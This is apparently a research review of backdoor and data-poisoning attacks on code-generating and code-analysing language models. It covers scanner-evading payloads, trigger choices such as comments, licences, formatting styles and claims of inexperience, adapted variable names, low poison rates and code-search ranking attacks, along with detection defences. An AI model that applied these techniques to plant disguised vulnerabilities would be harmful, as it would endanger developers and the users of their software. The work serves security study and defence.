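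- Data-flow analysis follows a value from where it enters the program, say a web form, to where it can do harm. The trail breaks if the program decides only at run time which component handles the next step.

These blind spots all arise because a scanner can only approximate what a program determines at run time. Its makers could have it flag any code it can't resolve, but harmless programs use the same techniques, so programmers would soon ignore the warnings. When Yan and colleagues ran five scanners with their full sets of security rules on rewritten versions of 30 vulnerabilities, the rewriting triggered no new warnings.

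OpenAI's GPT-4 rewrote the code, and three scanners (Semgrep, Bandit and Snyk Code) checked each version. The versions that evaded the most scanners while staying close to the structure of the original went into another round. It took three or four rounds on average to collect ten versions that passed all three scanners. The language model was essential to the method, since a set of 20 standard code transformations, applied at random to three of the weaknesses, yielded only two versions that passed all five scanners.

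For 15 vulnerabilities, five for each kind of rule, the paper reports that every rewritten version evaded Semgrep, Bandit and Snyk Code wherever those tools had a rule. This was guaranteed, because the process discarded every version that failed. The results for two scanners that were not used in the rewriting are more informative. SonarCloud missed between 94% and 100% of the versions, depending on the vulnerability, and CodeQL missed between 62% and 100%. A developer who uses a scanner that the attacker did not prepare for may therefore catch the payload, but probably will not.

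The disguise did not make the payload noticeably harder to learn. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned the 350-million-parameter CodeGen model on 80,000 files, of which 140 were poisoned and 20 were the unaltered originals. After one pass, prompts with the trigger comment produced the disguised cross-site scripting payload in 178 of 400 suggestions, compared with 154 for SIMPLE. Without the comment, it appeared in two. An unrelated import line was a much worse trigger. The payload appeared without it in 73 of 400 suggestions after one pass and 15 after three. The researchers checked the output by hand and found that 97.2% of the malicious suggestions were fully functional.

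The comparison sets the success of the three older attacks to zero because scanners could flag every insecure suggestion those attacks produced. This scoring is fair for a team that scans all its code, but if a team doesn't, SIMPLE is almost as dangerous as the newer attack and much less work for an attacker.

### Language models and programmers as reviewers

A language model asked to look for vulnerabilities could still detect them in some code that passed the scanners. Yan and colleagues therefore added a second stage of rewriting, which continued until GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 failed to recognise the weakness. They then showed GPT-4 each of the 15 disguised payloads ten times. GPT-4 missed nine of the payloads every time, and it missed the one it recognised most often in four of ten attempts. The extra rewriting also made the code less like the original, so it would look stranger to a human reader.

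In a separate test on 30 vulnerabilities, GPT-4 missed the planted vulnerability and flagged no new problem in 27 cases. On the same code, Meta's Llama-3 caught one of the 30 and Google's Gemini Advanced caught five. Neither of these two models had been used in the rewriting.

These counts favour the attacker in two ways. The researchers asked the models to report only confirmed vulnerabilities, and they counted an evasion whenever the answer failed to name the planted one. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 missed the cross-site scripting but warned of path traversal in the same few lines, which would have led a programmer to look at the code again. In the three remaining cases out of 30, GPT-4 flagged the disguise itself. Yan and colleagues discount this because GPT-4 also flagged harmless uses of the same techniques, including all 20 examples of one and 13 of 20 of another. That many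 false alarms would be tiresome for a programmer, but it is still reasonable to question a roundabout construction where one plain call would do.

All of these reviewers date from 2024 or earlier. Language models have become much better at programming since then, so the rates are weak evidence of how a current reviewer would perform. An attacker would also have a newer model to rewrite the code with.

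Yan and colleagues also tested whether people would accept the disguised code. Ten programmers with an average of 5.7 years' experience, six of them with a background in security, used an assistant built into their editor in a laboratory. For the first task, a small web application, a poisoned model supplied suggestions containing two payloads. Nine of the ten programmers accepted at least one payload unchanged. The tenth, dissatisfied with the code's quality, made small changes but left the payload in.

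The study is good evidence that programmers will accept working code without checking its security, at least in an exercise with no real consequences. The comparison with a clean model is weaker. Eight of the ten participants accepted the poisoned model's code and seven accepted the clean model's. This difference was not statistically significant, but with so few people only a very large one would have been. Everyone also used the poisoned model first and then the clean one on a different task, so the effect of the model can't be separated from the effects of task and order. Nobody received an undisguised payload, so the study doesn't show whether the disguise made people more or less suspicious.

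### Newer models and other scanners

CodeGen was a modest family of models even when these studies appeared, so the results may not apply to the models programmers use now. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) used TROJANPUZZLE against QwenCoder and StarCoder, and CODEBREAKER's scanner-evading payload against CodeLlama and QwenCoder. These models are more recent, though still not the largest. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, still used CodeGen to test a tool that traces the suggestions these attacks produce back to the poisoned files. The KIT group found that larger models were better at substituting words but not reliably easier to attack, so its results give no simple rule for extrapolating.

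Recent tests confirm that rule-based scanners are unreliable against poisoning. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) found that static analysis both missed poisoned training examples and flagged clean ones. *Poison with Style* (2026) tested CodeShield, a scanner from Meta, on vulnerable code from a poisoned model. CodeShield detected 75% of the cases in which a user's input could end up in an operating-system command, but none of the cases of path traversal, cross-site scripting or missing input checks. Vulnerable code can escape a scanner without being disguised, because a scanner also misses any fault for which it has no rule.

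The payload can also be code with no flaw. Aghakhani and colleagues give the example of a cloud company that poisons a model to recommend the company's libraries instead of a competitor's. The suggested code would be secure, so a security scanner would have nothing to report.

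## What activates the backdoor: comments, imports, metadata and coding style

A backdoored model is meant to produce insecure code only when the prompt contains the trigger, but the attacker usually can't type the prompt. An editor plugin builds it from the file the programmer is editing, sometimes adding a request from the programmer or a few lines of its own. The attacker can either plant a trigger in that material, which requires some access to the victim's files or software, or choose a trigger that already appears there.

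The table sorts the triggers researchers have used against models that write code. Rubel and colleagues counted the licence and copyright lines in a Python collection that favours permissive licences, so the MIT and Apache figures are probably too high for code in general. The import figure comes from the files Yan and colleagues collected.

| Trigger | Who puts it in the prompt | How often it occurs anyway | How a defender might notice it |
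|---|---|---|---|
| Odd words in a comment or docstring | The attacker, or someone who copies the attacker's code or prompt template | Almost never | Search the training data for rare phrases that recur |
| Import line | The programmer, by using the library | 0.12% of files used the function in question | Request the same code with and without the import |
| A certain kind of function, recognisable from its signature and first lines | The programmer | Whenever somebody writes such a function | Run ordinary security tests on functions of that kind |
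| Licence or copyright notice at the top of a file | The company or project | 0.13% for one GPL notice, 1.5% for MIT, 8.2% for Apache, about 9% for a common form of copyright line | Delete the notice and compare the suggestions |
| Author line | The developer or their editor | Mostly in that developer's files | Change the name and compare |
| Date | The user, or the software that builds the prompt | In every prompt that states the date, once it arrives | Test with future dates |
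| Statement about the user | The user | Unknown | Vary what test users say about themselves |
| Formatting style | An automatic formatter | 68% of popular Python projects enforce some style | Reformat the code and compare |

Most of the checks in the last column help only a defender who already suspects the right kind of cue.

### Planted cues and natural cues

A model easily learns to respond to a rare string because the string has no competing associations in the training data. *AKRASIA* (2026), which attacks code models that reason before they answer, used a language model to write comments of two to five rare words. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) gives the example of a docstring phrase that makes a model skip the certificate check on an encrypted connection. For their own tests, the researchers trained CodeBERT, an older model, to describe code. Every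 attack they tried worked on all triggered inputs, even when they poisoned only 1% of the dataset.

Getting the trigger string into the victim's prompt is difficult. Rubel and colleagues suggest a way to do it in open-source projects. An unknown contributor does minor maintenance and leaves a harmless-looking author comment in the files. Reviewers would examine a stranger's code closely, but they might let a comment through. Later, a trusted contributor opens one of those files and accepts the model's insecure suggestion, which reviewers check less strictly because they trust that person. The plan works only if the trusted contributor uses the poisoned model, and the project's history would record who added the comment.

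A trigger that the victims write themselves needs no such access. The attacker only has to read some of their code or guess what it contains, and a company's name is often a safe guess. But in Rubel and colleagues' preliminary tests, their copying attack did badly when the trigger was a widespread comment such as a licence text. They suspect that the models had learned to ignore such comments in pre-training. A licence notice also sits at the top of the file, and CodeGen's context window is only 2,048 tokens, so the notice may be out of range by the time the programmer reaches the relevant line. The researchers placed it within 150 lines of the payload, which they concede is not always realistic. Longer context windows reduce this problem for the attacker.

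Natural cues also make triggers less precise. When the trigger was a specific comment, Yan and colleagues' scanner-evading payload hardly ever appeared without it. The payload appeared without its trigger more often when the trigger was a line importing the page-rendering function of Flask, a Python web framework. After one pass through the training data, the payload appeared in 157 of 400 suggestions with the line and 32 of 400 without it. After three passes, the counts were 113 and 10. Yan and colleagues think the model has trouble treating an import as a signal because it looks like normal code the model has already learned. The test may also have contributed, since all the prompts came from files that used this function, and most of those files presumably already imported it.

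Yan and colleagues also tried an attack with no inserted trigger, in which the model is meant to suggest the payload whenever a programmer writes a function that renders a web page. This targets everyone who writes such a function, including anyone testing the model's security. For about 40% of prompts, at least one of fifty suggestions contained the disguised payload.

### How false triggers expose a backdoor

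Suppose programmers send a poisoned model a million prompts, and 0.01% of them, or 100, contain the trigger. If the attack succeeds on 90% of those, the intended victims receive 90 payloads. If the false-trigger rate is 0.1%, the other 999,900 prompts yield about 1,000 more. About eleven out of twelve payloads then go to people the attacker was not targeting, any of whom may report it. The false-trigger rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 prompts, for stray payloads not to outnumber intended ones.

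Published tests are too small to detect a payload rate as low as 0.009% on clean prompts. Yan and colleagues saw no payload in 400 clean suggestions after the second pass with their comment trigger. Even if those suggestions were independent, the true rate could be as high as 0.7%. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 0.009%, a tester would need about 33,000 clean prompts without a payload.

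When the trigger is common, intended payloads are a bigger risk to the attacker than stray ones. If 9% of the million prompts contain a copyright line, the same success and false-trigger rates give 81,000 intended payloads and 910 stray ones.

The calculation assumes that the payload could appear in any prompt. Researchers usually measure false triggers on prompts where the weakness fits, but it does not fit most real prompts, so there would be fewer stray payloads than calculated. A stray payload also exposes the backdoor only if it looks suspicious. A script that uploads the user's files will, but a mistake that clean models also make may pass for an accident.

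Poisoning more of the training data can raise the false-trigger rate without improving the attack. An unreviewed preprint from July 2026 describes LoRA adapters for the 350-million-parameter CodeGen model, trained on 17,715 Python functions with various triggers, including three comments that resembled routine notes. With 1% of the functions poisoned, the model produced the payload for 82.8% of triggered prompts and 0.5% of clean ones. At 5%, the rates were 90.7% and 2.0%. At 20%, the success rate was still about 91%, but the model also produced a payload for one in six clean prompts.

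Triggers made of changes to the code itself, such as renamed variables, did much worse. At a poison rate of 5%, split among five such triggers, they succeeded on 31.0% of prompts, with a false-trigger rate of 17.5%. Most adapters trained on a single change also produced the payload in 35% to 55% of cases for changes absent from their training data, as if they had learned to respond to odd-looking code in general. These results call for caution because the preprint contains errors. It reports 61 trained models but lists only 51, and the adapter trained on renamed functions responds to its own trigger 55.5% of the time in one table and 5% in another.

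### Users who say they cannot program

Wu and Sang (2024), in *A Disguised Wolf Is More Harmful Than a Toothless Tiger*, chose a trigger that makes even a successful attack less likely to be detected. Their models add malicious code only if the prompt says the user cannot write code. Such a user probably can't review code either, so the attacker can use a conspicuous payload, such as commands that download and run another program. An expert who makes the same request without that statement should get clean code.

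Researchers fine-tuned five open models of 3 to 15 billion parameters on 17,997 Python examples and tested them on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short programming tasks. With 20% of the training examples poisoned, most of the models added the payload to every triggered answer. At 5%, the success rate for a short payload ranged from 27% on the smallest model to 100% on a Code Llama model. Longer payloads were harder to learn. The rate on a DeepSeek model fell from 95% to 71% when the payload grew from 38 to 732 characters.

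Users won't all word the trigger sentence the same way, so Wu and Sang trained models on up to ten versions of it and tested them on five others. Training on more versions made the new ones activate the backdoor more often. The attacker therefore doesn't have to predict the user's wording, as they would with an exact string.

None of the 164 clean prompts produced the payload, but with a sample that size the true false-trigger rate could still be as high as 1.8%. The clean prompts also left out the hardest cases, because they were bare programming tasks that did not describe the user. The results therefore don't show how a model would treat an experienced programmer who mentions being new to Python. The trigger that Wu and Sang call user behaviour is an explicit statement, and they did not test whether a model can recognise a beginner from a clumsily worded request.

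### Formatting as the trigger

Programs such as Black and Yapf reformat Python code according to fixed rules for line breaks, indentation and spacing, without changing what the code does. Many developers have their editor run one automatically. *Poison with Style* (ICML 2026) uses this formatting as the trigger. The attacker poisons an open model and publishes it on a hub such as Hugging Face, advertising it as good at matching a developer's style. The victim's formatter then inserts the trigger throughout the file.

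Models have to learn to pay attention to formatting first. When the researchers gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B code in five styles, the style of the prompt made little difference to the formatting of its completions. They therefore fine-tuned it in two steps:

- In the first step, the model saw about 100,000 real Python files, divided equally among the five styles, and learned to restore a missing function in the style of the file.
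- In the second step, it learned to write a vulnerable function if the surrounding code was in Yapf style and a secure one if the code was unformatted.

In both steps, the training answers began with a sentence identifying the style, so the model generates that sentence before any code. The editor would hide the sentence from the developer. When the researchers merged the two steps into one on a smaller model, the backdoor did not form.

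The second step needed many vulnerable functions, and the researchers could not find enough good ones in public code. They scanned 6 million files with CodeQL and fine-tuned models on what it flagged, but the vulnerability rate for cross-site scripting was only 2.3%. They then generated their own data. GPT-4 proposed tasks in fields such as healthcare and finance, the Qwen model wrote scripts for them around known secure and vulnerable functions, and CodeQL sorted the roughly 119,000 results. The researchers also gave each example a counterpart with the opposite formatting and security, so that only the formatting predicted the weakness. Half of the examples in this step were poisoned, and the training sets ranged from 13,638 to 32,706 examples per weakness.

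The next table gives the share of completions that CodeQL flagged for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, with Yapf formatting and without any.

| Weakness | Generated scripts: Yapf / unformatted | Real scripts where the weakness fits: Yapf / unformatted | Random real scripts: Yapf / unformatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing input checks (CWE-20) | 94.9% / 3.2% | 90.9% / 5.8% | 46.8% / 1.4% |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 87.6% / 12.8% | 64.8% / 5.4% | 29.8% / 0.0% |
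| Operating-system command injection (CWE-78) | 93.0% / 24.4% | 80.9% / 3.6% | 30.8% / 0.4% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 94.1% / 17.7% | 95.2% / 9.5% | 83.2% / 0.6% |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 67.2% / 25.3% | 35.3% / 1.1% | 1.0% / 0.0% |

The paper's headline figure of 95% is for missing input checks on generated scripts, which resemble the training data. Rates were lower on real code for most weaknesses, and the rate for SQL injection fell by almost half. The high rates for unformatted generated scripts mostly don't come from the backdoor. The original model wrote path traversal flaws in 29.3% of them, so the poisoned model was safer on those prompts. The attack also worked on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and an older 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. It produced missing input checks in 82.5% to 97.6% of triggered completions, but SQL injection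 in only 27.5% on the DeepSeek model.

The researchers also trained models with a fixed phrase about the date, as in the earlier Sleeper Agents experiment. On generated scripts, this trigger produced path traversal 70.3% of the time, compared with 87.6% for formatting. On real scripts, it led models to omit input checks about as often as formatting did, but with more false triggers (13.2% against 5.8%). A natural cue can therefore be more precise than a fixed string. According to the researchers, this is because formatting runs through the whole file, while a phrase occurs in one place.

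According to the abstract, the attack lowers scores by less than 5% on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python tasks, but the drops in the paper's results are larger. The model with the backdoor for missing input checks fell from 85.4% to 80.0% on HumanEval (5.4 percentage points) and from 90.5% to 83.6% on MBPP (6.9 points). The SQL injection model lost 11.6 points on HumanEval. Someone who compared the published model with the original would see the difference but might attribute it to ordinary fine-tuning.

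A more serious gap is that every clean prompt was unformatted. The researchers reviewed the top 100 Python projects on GitHub and found that 68% of those that hold code and accept contributions enforce a style. Much of the code given to a poisoned model would therefore be in Black or some other style, and the paper does not report how often a model trained to react to Yapf also reacts to those styles. Yapf is the most distinctive of the five, so it is the best case for the attacker. When Black was the trigger, 48.4% of completions for unformatted generated scripts contained command injection, twice the figure for Yapf.

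Yapf users can change the formatter's settings. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, changing one setting lowered the attack's success rate at producing code with missing input checks from about 97% to 91%. With extra training on altered versions of the style, the rate stayed above 98% for up to five changes. This training would help an attacker reach teams that have adjusted their formatter, but it may also make the model more likely to respond to similar styles.

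CodeQL both selected the vulnerable training examples and evaluated the results. It therefore flagged every success in the table, and a team that ran it with the same rules would have been warned each time. But asking the model for secure code made almost no difference.

A developer could also reformat the code in a different style before the model reads it, without changing what the program does. The researchers altered Yapf's settings but did not test another formatter. A tester who read the model's raw output would have another clue in the sentence about formatting that precedes the code.

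## Triggers that do not change what the program does

Many code models analyse code instead of writing it. They summarise functions, suggest names for them, look for defects or judge whether two pieces of code do the same thing (clone detection). The trigger for such a model sits in the program under analysis. The attacker may well have written that program, and in that case does not need to get the trigger into someone else's prompt. If a company screens outside contributions with a backdoored defect detector, a malicious file that carries the trigger will pass.

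A poisoned summariser can do similar harm. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, point to tools that describe pull requests for reviewers, and give the example of a shop whose code lets a customer redeem a valuable coupon more than once. A defect detector may miss this flaw because it has no information about the shop's rules. An accurate summary could reveal the flaw, but a backdoored summariser could leave it out.

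The malicious program still has to work, so the trigger must be a semantics-preserving change, an edit that leaves what the program does unchanged. Researchers mostly use dead code or renamed variables. Here is a harmless function in its original form, with dead code, and with a renamed variable:

```python
def total(price, tax):
    result = price + tax
    return result

def total(price, tax):
    if 1 < 0:
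        print("hello")
    result = price + tax
    return result

def total(price, tax):
    apple = price + tax
    return apple
```

All three versions return the same sum. The second never prints anything because 1 is never less than 0. A compiler would delete a condition this simple, but an attacker can write one that is harder for the compiler to analyse. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020) note in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* that a widely used compiler at its highest optimisation setting doesn't detect that a sine is never below −2.

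### Fixed and generated dead code

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi trained models to predict a function's name from its body, using about 490,000 Java functions or 408,000 Python functions. One model read the code as a sequence of tokens, and another, code2seq, read it as paths through the syntax tree. The fixed trigger was the same dead statement at the start of every poisoned function. The grammatical trigger was a new dead statement each time, made from an "if" or "while", an impossible comparison and a random message.

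With 1% of the training data poisoned, the models gave between 93.6% and 99.9% of triggered functions the attacker's chosen name, "create entry". Accuracy on clean functions hardly changed. The generated statements worked almost as well as triggers as the fixed statement did, so the models had learned a more general pattern than one particular line of text.

Making the payload depend on the input was much harder. When the payload was the correct name with "new" in front, the success rate stayed below 70% even with 10% of the data poisoned, and in Python it was below 18%. This test was strict because the rest of the name had to match too.

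The researchers then searched for the poisoned examples with spectral signatures, which rank training examples by how unusual their internal representations are. With 5% of the data poisoned and a fixed payload, the method found nearly every poisoned example for the token-sequence model, and retraining without them removed the backdoor. At 1% it was unreliable. On code2seq, the better of two variants of the method found 64.5% of the examples with the fixed trigger, but the retrained model still gave the name the attacker chose 88.6% of the time.

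### Triggers adapted to each program

*Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models* (2022) extended these attacks to defect detection, clone detection and code repair. Its attack framework, CodePoisoner, had an average success rate of 98.6%. Wang and colleagues describe a version of the attack in which a code model reads the lines before the insertion point and writes a snippet that fits them. The triggers therefore differ between programs, so a text search for one won't find the others.

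Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, adapted variable names instead. Their attack, AFRAIDOOR, starts with a small stand-in model C that the attacker trains on clean data. The attacker replaces every local variable in a program with a placeholder, which gives a sketch s, and calculates how far the stand-in's output is from the payload y\*. This error is L(C(s), y\*). For a variable v that occurs at the positions P, the attacker picks the word w that minimises

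(1/|P|) Σ ∂L(C(s), y\*)/∂sᵢ,w, summed over the positions i in P.

A strongly negative value means that putting w in those positions should bring the output closer to the payload. If the best word isn't a legal name or the program already uses it, the attacker takes the next best. For a payload about loading data, for instance, the method might rename "path" to "data". The poisoned program then resembles programs for which the payload would be a suitable output, so it stands out less in the training set.

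The researchers tested the attack on CodeBERT, PLBART and CodeT5, which they fine-tuned on 300,000 Python functions, 5% of them poisoned. The payload for summaries was a sentence claiming that the function safely loads training data. The table averages the three models' success rates. The researchers used spectral signatures to filter both the training data and the inputs at test time. The detection column is for a filter that removes exactly as many examples as the attacker planted.

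| Task | Trigger | Poisoned examples found | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Fixed dead code | 94.7% | 100% | 8.2% |
| Summaries | Generated dead code | 95.0% | 100% | 9.7% |
| Summaries | Adapted names | 1.4% | 95.9% | 93.0% |
| Function names | Fixed dead code | 89.3% | 100% | 12.7% |
| Function names | Generated dead code | 74.5% | 100% | 14.4% |
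| Function names | Adapted names | 29.8% | 97.8% | 77.1% |

On summaries, the filter caught a smaller share of the examples poisoned with adapted names than the roughly 5% that removing 5% of all examples at random would have caught. But Yang and colleagues applied the filter only to the output of CodeBERT's encoder. A different internal representation might have exposed the adapted names, since Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi had found that the choice of representation can determine whether the method works.

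Three software engineers also looked for poisoned examples by hand, in samples of 375 functions. They found all of the examples with fixed dead code and 88.9% of those with generated dead code, but only 4.5% of those with adapted names. Nearly all the functions they flagged in that last sample were clean. One engineer noticed a repeated statement in the fixed-trigger sample and found the rest with the editor's search function. The difference in detection rates is convincing, but three people are too few to support the significance level the paper reports for their completion times (p < 0.01).

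According to *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (2026), AFRAIDOOR chooses each name independently of the others, and its triggers become less effective on code from a different source than the attacker's data.

### Planting the backdoor before fine-tuning

All of these attacks poison the data for one task. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-target Backdoor Attacks for Code Pre-trained Models*, poison the pre-trained model instead, so the attacker doesn't need to know what users will fine-tune it for. Their training poisons both the sequences that the model learns to produce and the internal token representations that a classifier would later build on. They report effective attacks on two code-understanding tasks and three code-generation tasks, across seven datasets.

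This is model poisoning, and one poisoned model can compromise many applications. The backdoor may survive even when users fine-tune the model on clean data.

### How few poisoned examples are enough

Most earlier studies poisoned more than 1% of the data. In a collection of half a million functions, 1% means 5,000 poisoned ones, which would be hard to plant through pull requests. Wang and colleagues therefore tested much lower rates on models that summarise Java functions. They also varied the size of the dataset, the type and length of the trigger, the rarity of its words, the number of passes through the data, the batch size (how many examples the model processes before each update of its weights) and the randomness of the output. The study appeared at the software-engineering conference ASE as *Backdoors in Code Summarizers: How Bad Is It?*

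With 10,000 training functions, one poisoned example had no effect, but ten usually produced a success rate above 80%. Half of the repositories in the full Java collection contribute at least 20 functions each, so the researchers also tested 20 poisoned functions in larger sets. The next table gives the success rates for two models. The attack never worked on a third model, PLBART, in sets of 100,000 to 300,000 functions.

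| Trigger | CodeT5: 300,000 / 454,451 functions | CodeT5+: 300,000 / 454,451 functions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dead code | 82.9% / 2.2% | 61.1% / 2.9% |
| Generated dead code | 51.8% / 14.1% | 10.3% / 0.2% |
| Comment written by a code model | under 2% / 0% | about 49% / 0.02% |

With 20 poisoned functions out of 454,451, the best success rate was 14.1%, so the abstract's claim that this number successfully implants a backdoor is true only in a weak sense. The result for 300,000 functions is much stronger evidence that a single repository could be enough.

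These results show that very low poison rates can work. A rate of 0.01% had no effect when it meant one poisoned function in 10,000, but all three triggers worked when it meant 20 in 200,000. The poisoned share still matters, because the triggers were less effective in a dataset of 454,451 functions than in one of 300,000.

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi found that generated dead code works almost as well as fixed dead code, but Wang and colleagues found that fixed dead code was consistently more effective at poison rates of 0.1% or less. At those rates, comments written by a model were the least effective triggers. Longer triggers worked better, while rare words helped only slightly. More training sometimes weakened the backdoor. With five poisoned functions in 10,000, the success rate of fixed dead code on CodeT5+ fell from over 90% after four training passes to about 25% after ten. The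 researchers think the model had begun to memorise the poisoned functions whole instead of learning the trigger.

Batch size had the largest effect on the success rate. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the average fell from over 80% with one example per update to under 5% with 32. Most of the study's other results, including the headline figures, come from a batch size of one, which suits a small graphics card but not large-scale training. For the same number of passes through the data, a batch size of 32 also gives about one thirty-second as many updates as a batch size of one, and PLBART's summaries became nearly useless at that setting. Some of the backdoors may therefore have failed because the models had learned less overall.

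Spectral signatures found none of the poisoned functions in two tests, one with eight among 10,000 functions and the other with 20 among 300,000. However, the researchers let the method flag only one and a half times as many functions as they had planted, or 12 and 30. A developer could discard far more than 12 of 10,000 functions without losing much of the training data, and the researchers did not test whether flagging more would have caught any poisoned ones.

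### Backdoors that nobody planted

In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) systematically searched for natural backdoors, which Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, in models with no known poisoning. They used trigger inversion, which works backwards from an output to the words that produce it. They looked only for triggers that were variable or function names, in 44 combinations of model, task and desired output.

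On defect detection, the variable names they found changed an average of 68.1% of the targeted verdicts by UniXcoder, 37.7% by CodeBERT and 6.4% by CodeT5. Planted backdoors changed close to 100% for all three. The detectors were right only 60% to 66% of the time without an attack, so many of their verdicts may have been uncertain enough for an odd variable name to change them.

The effect was much weaker when the model had to produce text or code. On the same three models, the success rate was between 1% and 22% for summaries and between 1% and 9% for code repair. For summaries by StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder, two newer models with just over a billion parameters, the rate was between 3% and 10%. The researchers also trained a small model to imitate GPT-3.5 and found three triggers in it. One of them also worked on GPT-3.5 in 12% of cases.

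Chen and colleagues trace these cues to imbalances in the training data. Each trigger they analysed for code search and summarisation contained at least one word that occurs unusually often with the desired output, and removing that word weakened the trigger far more than removing other words. Changing seven training settings, such as the learning rate, made little difference.

Some of these cues barely qualify as backdoors. The trigger that made summaries mention reading, for example, contained the word "Read" several times. A variable with that name is evidence that a function reads something, even if the model gives it too much weight. The researchers concede that the boundary between a legitimate clue and a natural backdoor is not always clear. The triggers are not always natural, either. One trigger for a defect detector joined five words, one of which never occurs in the dataset.

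Natural backdoors complicate any accusation of sabotage. A variable name that makes a detector pass flawed code does not by itself prove that anyone planted it. A success rate near 100% would be more suspicious than one of 40%. In Chen and colleagues' tests on CodeBERT, inputs with a planted trigger also formed a separate cluster in the model's internal representation, while those with a natural trigger stayed mixed in with clean ones. But the lack of a cluster would not clear a suspect, since AFRAIDOOR's poisoned examples are designed to blend in. Finding the poisoned training examples, and showing that the effect disappears when the model is retrained without them, would be more convincing. An investigator would still have to show that someone wrote those examples to plant the backdoor.

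### From reading code to writing it

The success rates in these studies are a poor guide to how well the attacks would work on models that write code. The payload is usually a single verdict, a short name or a fixed sentence, whereas a vulnerability has to fit the code around it to be useful to an attacker. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's success rates fell sharply when the output had to depend on the input. Renamed variables and similar changes were also weak triggers in the July 2026 preprint on CodeGen.

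An attacker can rename every variable in a file they submit to a defect detector, but they can use this kind of trigger against a code-writing model only if the prompt includes code they wrote.

The findings about training are more likely to carry over. Aghakhani and colleagues' experiments on code completion also suggested that both the number and the share of poisoned examples matter, and that long training can weaken a backdoor. Neither group tested models as large as those programmers use now, so it is unknown how many poisoned examples an attacker would need for a model of that size.

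## Poisoning code search so that a bad snippet ranks first

In code search, as in defect detection, an attacker can put the trigger in a program they wrote. A developer types a query such as "read a text file", and the search engine returns existing functions from a large collection, with the best match first. *BadCS* (Qi, Yang and colleagues, 2023) cites studies in which developers spent 19% of their development time looking for usable snippets. Developers are more likely to copy a vulnerable function if it appears near the top of the list.

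### How a search model ranks snippets

Older search engines matched keywords. A neural code search model turns the query and every snippet into vectors (lists of numbers) and ranks the snippets by how closely their vectors point in the same direction as the query's. It learns from functions paired with their comments, which stand in for queries. Training moves the vector of each comment closer to that of its own function and away from those of other functions. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

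s(q, c) = (q · c) / (|q| |c|)

Here q is the query's vector and c is the snippet's. The top line multiplies the numbers in the same positions and adds the results, and the bottom line divides by the vectors' lengths. A score of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction.

Real vectors have a hundred or more numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the query "read a text file" has the vector (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1. The first snippet below scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96.

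| Snippet | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a text file and closes it | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
| Lists the files in a folder | (1.0, 0.0) | 0.80 |
| Opens any file a visitor names, without checking the path | (0.0, 1.0) | 0.60 |

Now suppose the model has a backdoor that links the word "file" in a query to a certain token in a snippet. The attacker adds the token to the third snippet, and the model then encodes the snippet as the vector (0.70, 0.71). The snippet's score rises to 0.99, and it moves from last place to first.

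### Linking a word in the query to a token in the code

The attacker picks a target word that developers often search for and plants the trigger in training functions whose comments contain that word. These functions can be harmless, so a security scan of the training data would find nothing. Later, the attacker puts the same trigger in a vulnerable function and gets that function into the collection that the engine searches.

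Yao Wan and colleagues demonstrated this attack in 2022 in *You See What I Want You to See*. Their trigger was a few lines of dead code containing a log message, either fixed or generated, as in Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's attacks.

The BADCODE attack in *Backdooring Neural Code Search* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead adds a short token to a function or variable name, for example turning "function" into "function_aux". Programmers often extend names this way. When the researchers rename a variable, they choose the one that occurs least often in the function, so that few places look different.

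The token has to be one that the model can easily associate with the target word. Sun and colleagues collect the functions whose comments contain the word, count the tokens in their code, and discard the programming language's keywords and any tokens that are also common with other target words. "Get" and "name", for example, are frequent in functions about both files and data, so they are weak evidence of either. The tokens left for "file" include "rb" and "wb", which Python programmers write when they open a file in binary mode.

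The choice of tokens made a large difference. With "file" as the target word, four random tokens left the altered snippets 45% of the way down the results on average, and four common but unspecific tokens left them at 49%. Four tokens chosen by the full method raised them to 21%.

In one example, the query was "return whether the given URI is valid". The results included a function from OAuthLib, a Python authorisation library, with a known flaw that could let an attacker disrupt a web application. A clean model ranked the function 13th, but a backdoored model ranked it first after the researchers added "sh" to a name in it.

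### What the ranks mean

The main measure is the average normalised rank, which divides a snippet's position by the length of the list and averages the result over all queries:

ANR = (1/|Q|) Σ Rank(Qᵢ, s′)/|S|

Q is the set of queries, s′ is the snippet with the trigger, and S is the full list. Position 110 in a list of 1,000 gives 11%, and a lower percentage is better for the attacker.

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT and CodeT5 on Python functions from CodeSearchNet, a public collection that includes 457,461 pairs of Python functions and comments. They reran Wan and colleagues' attack for comparison. The table averages results over both models and three target words, "file", "data" and "return", for snippets that started halfway down the list. The last column is the mean reciprocal rank on clean queries, which is the average of scores that are 1 when the right function comes first,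 1/2 when it comes second, and so on.

| Attack | Average normalised rank | Snippets lifted into the top five | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.36% | not reported | 0.928 |
| Fixed dead code | 27.72% | 0.03% | 0.924 |
| Generated dead code | 31.42% | 0.00% | 0.925 |
| BADCODE, one token | 11.13% | 1.58% | 0.923 |
| BADCODE, five tokens in rotation | 23.24% | 0.00% | 0.918 |

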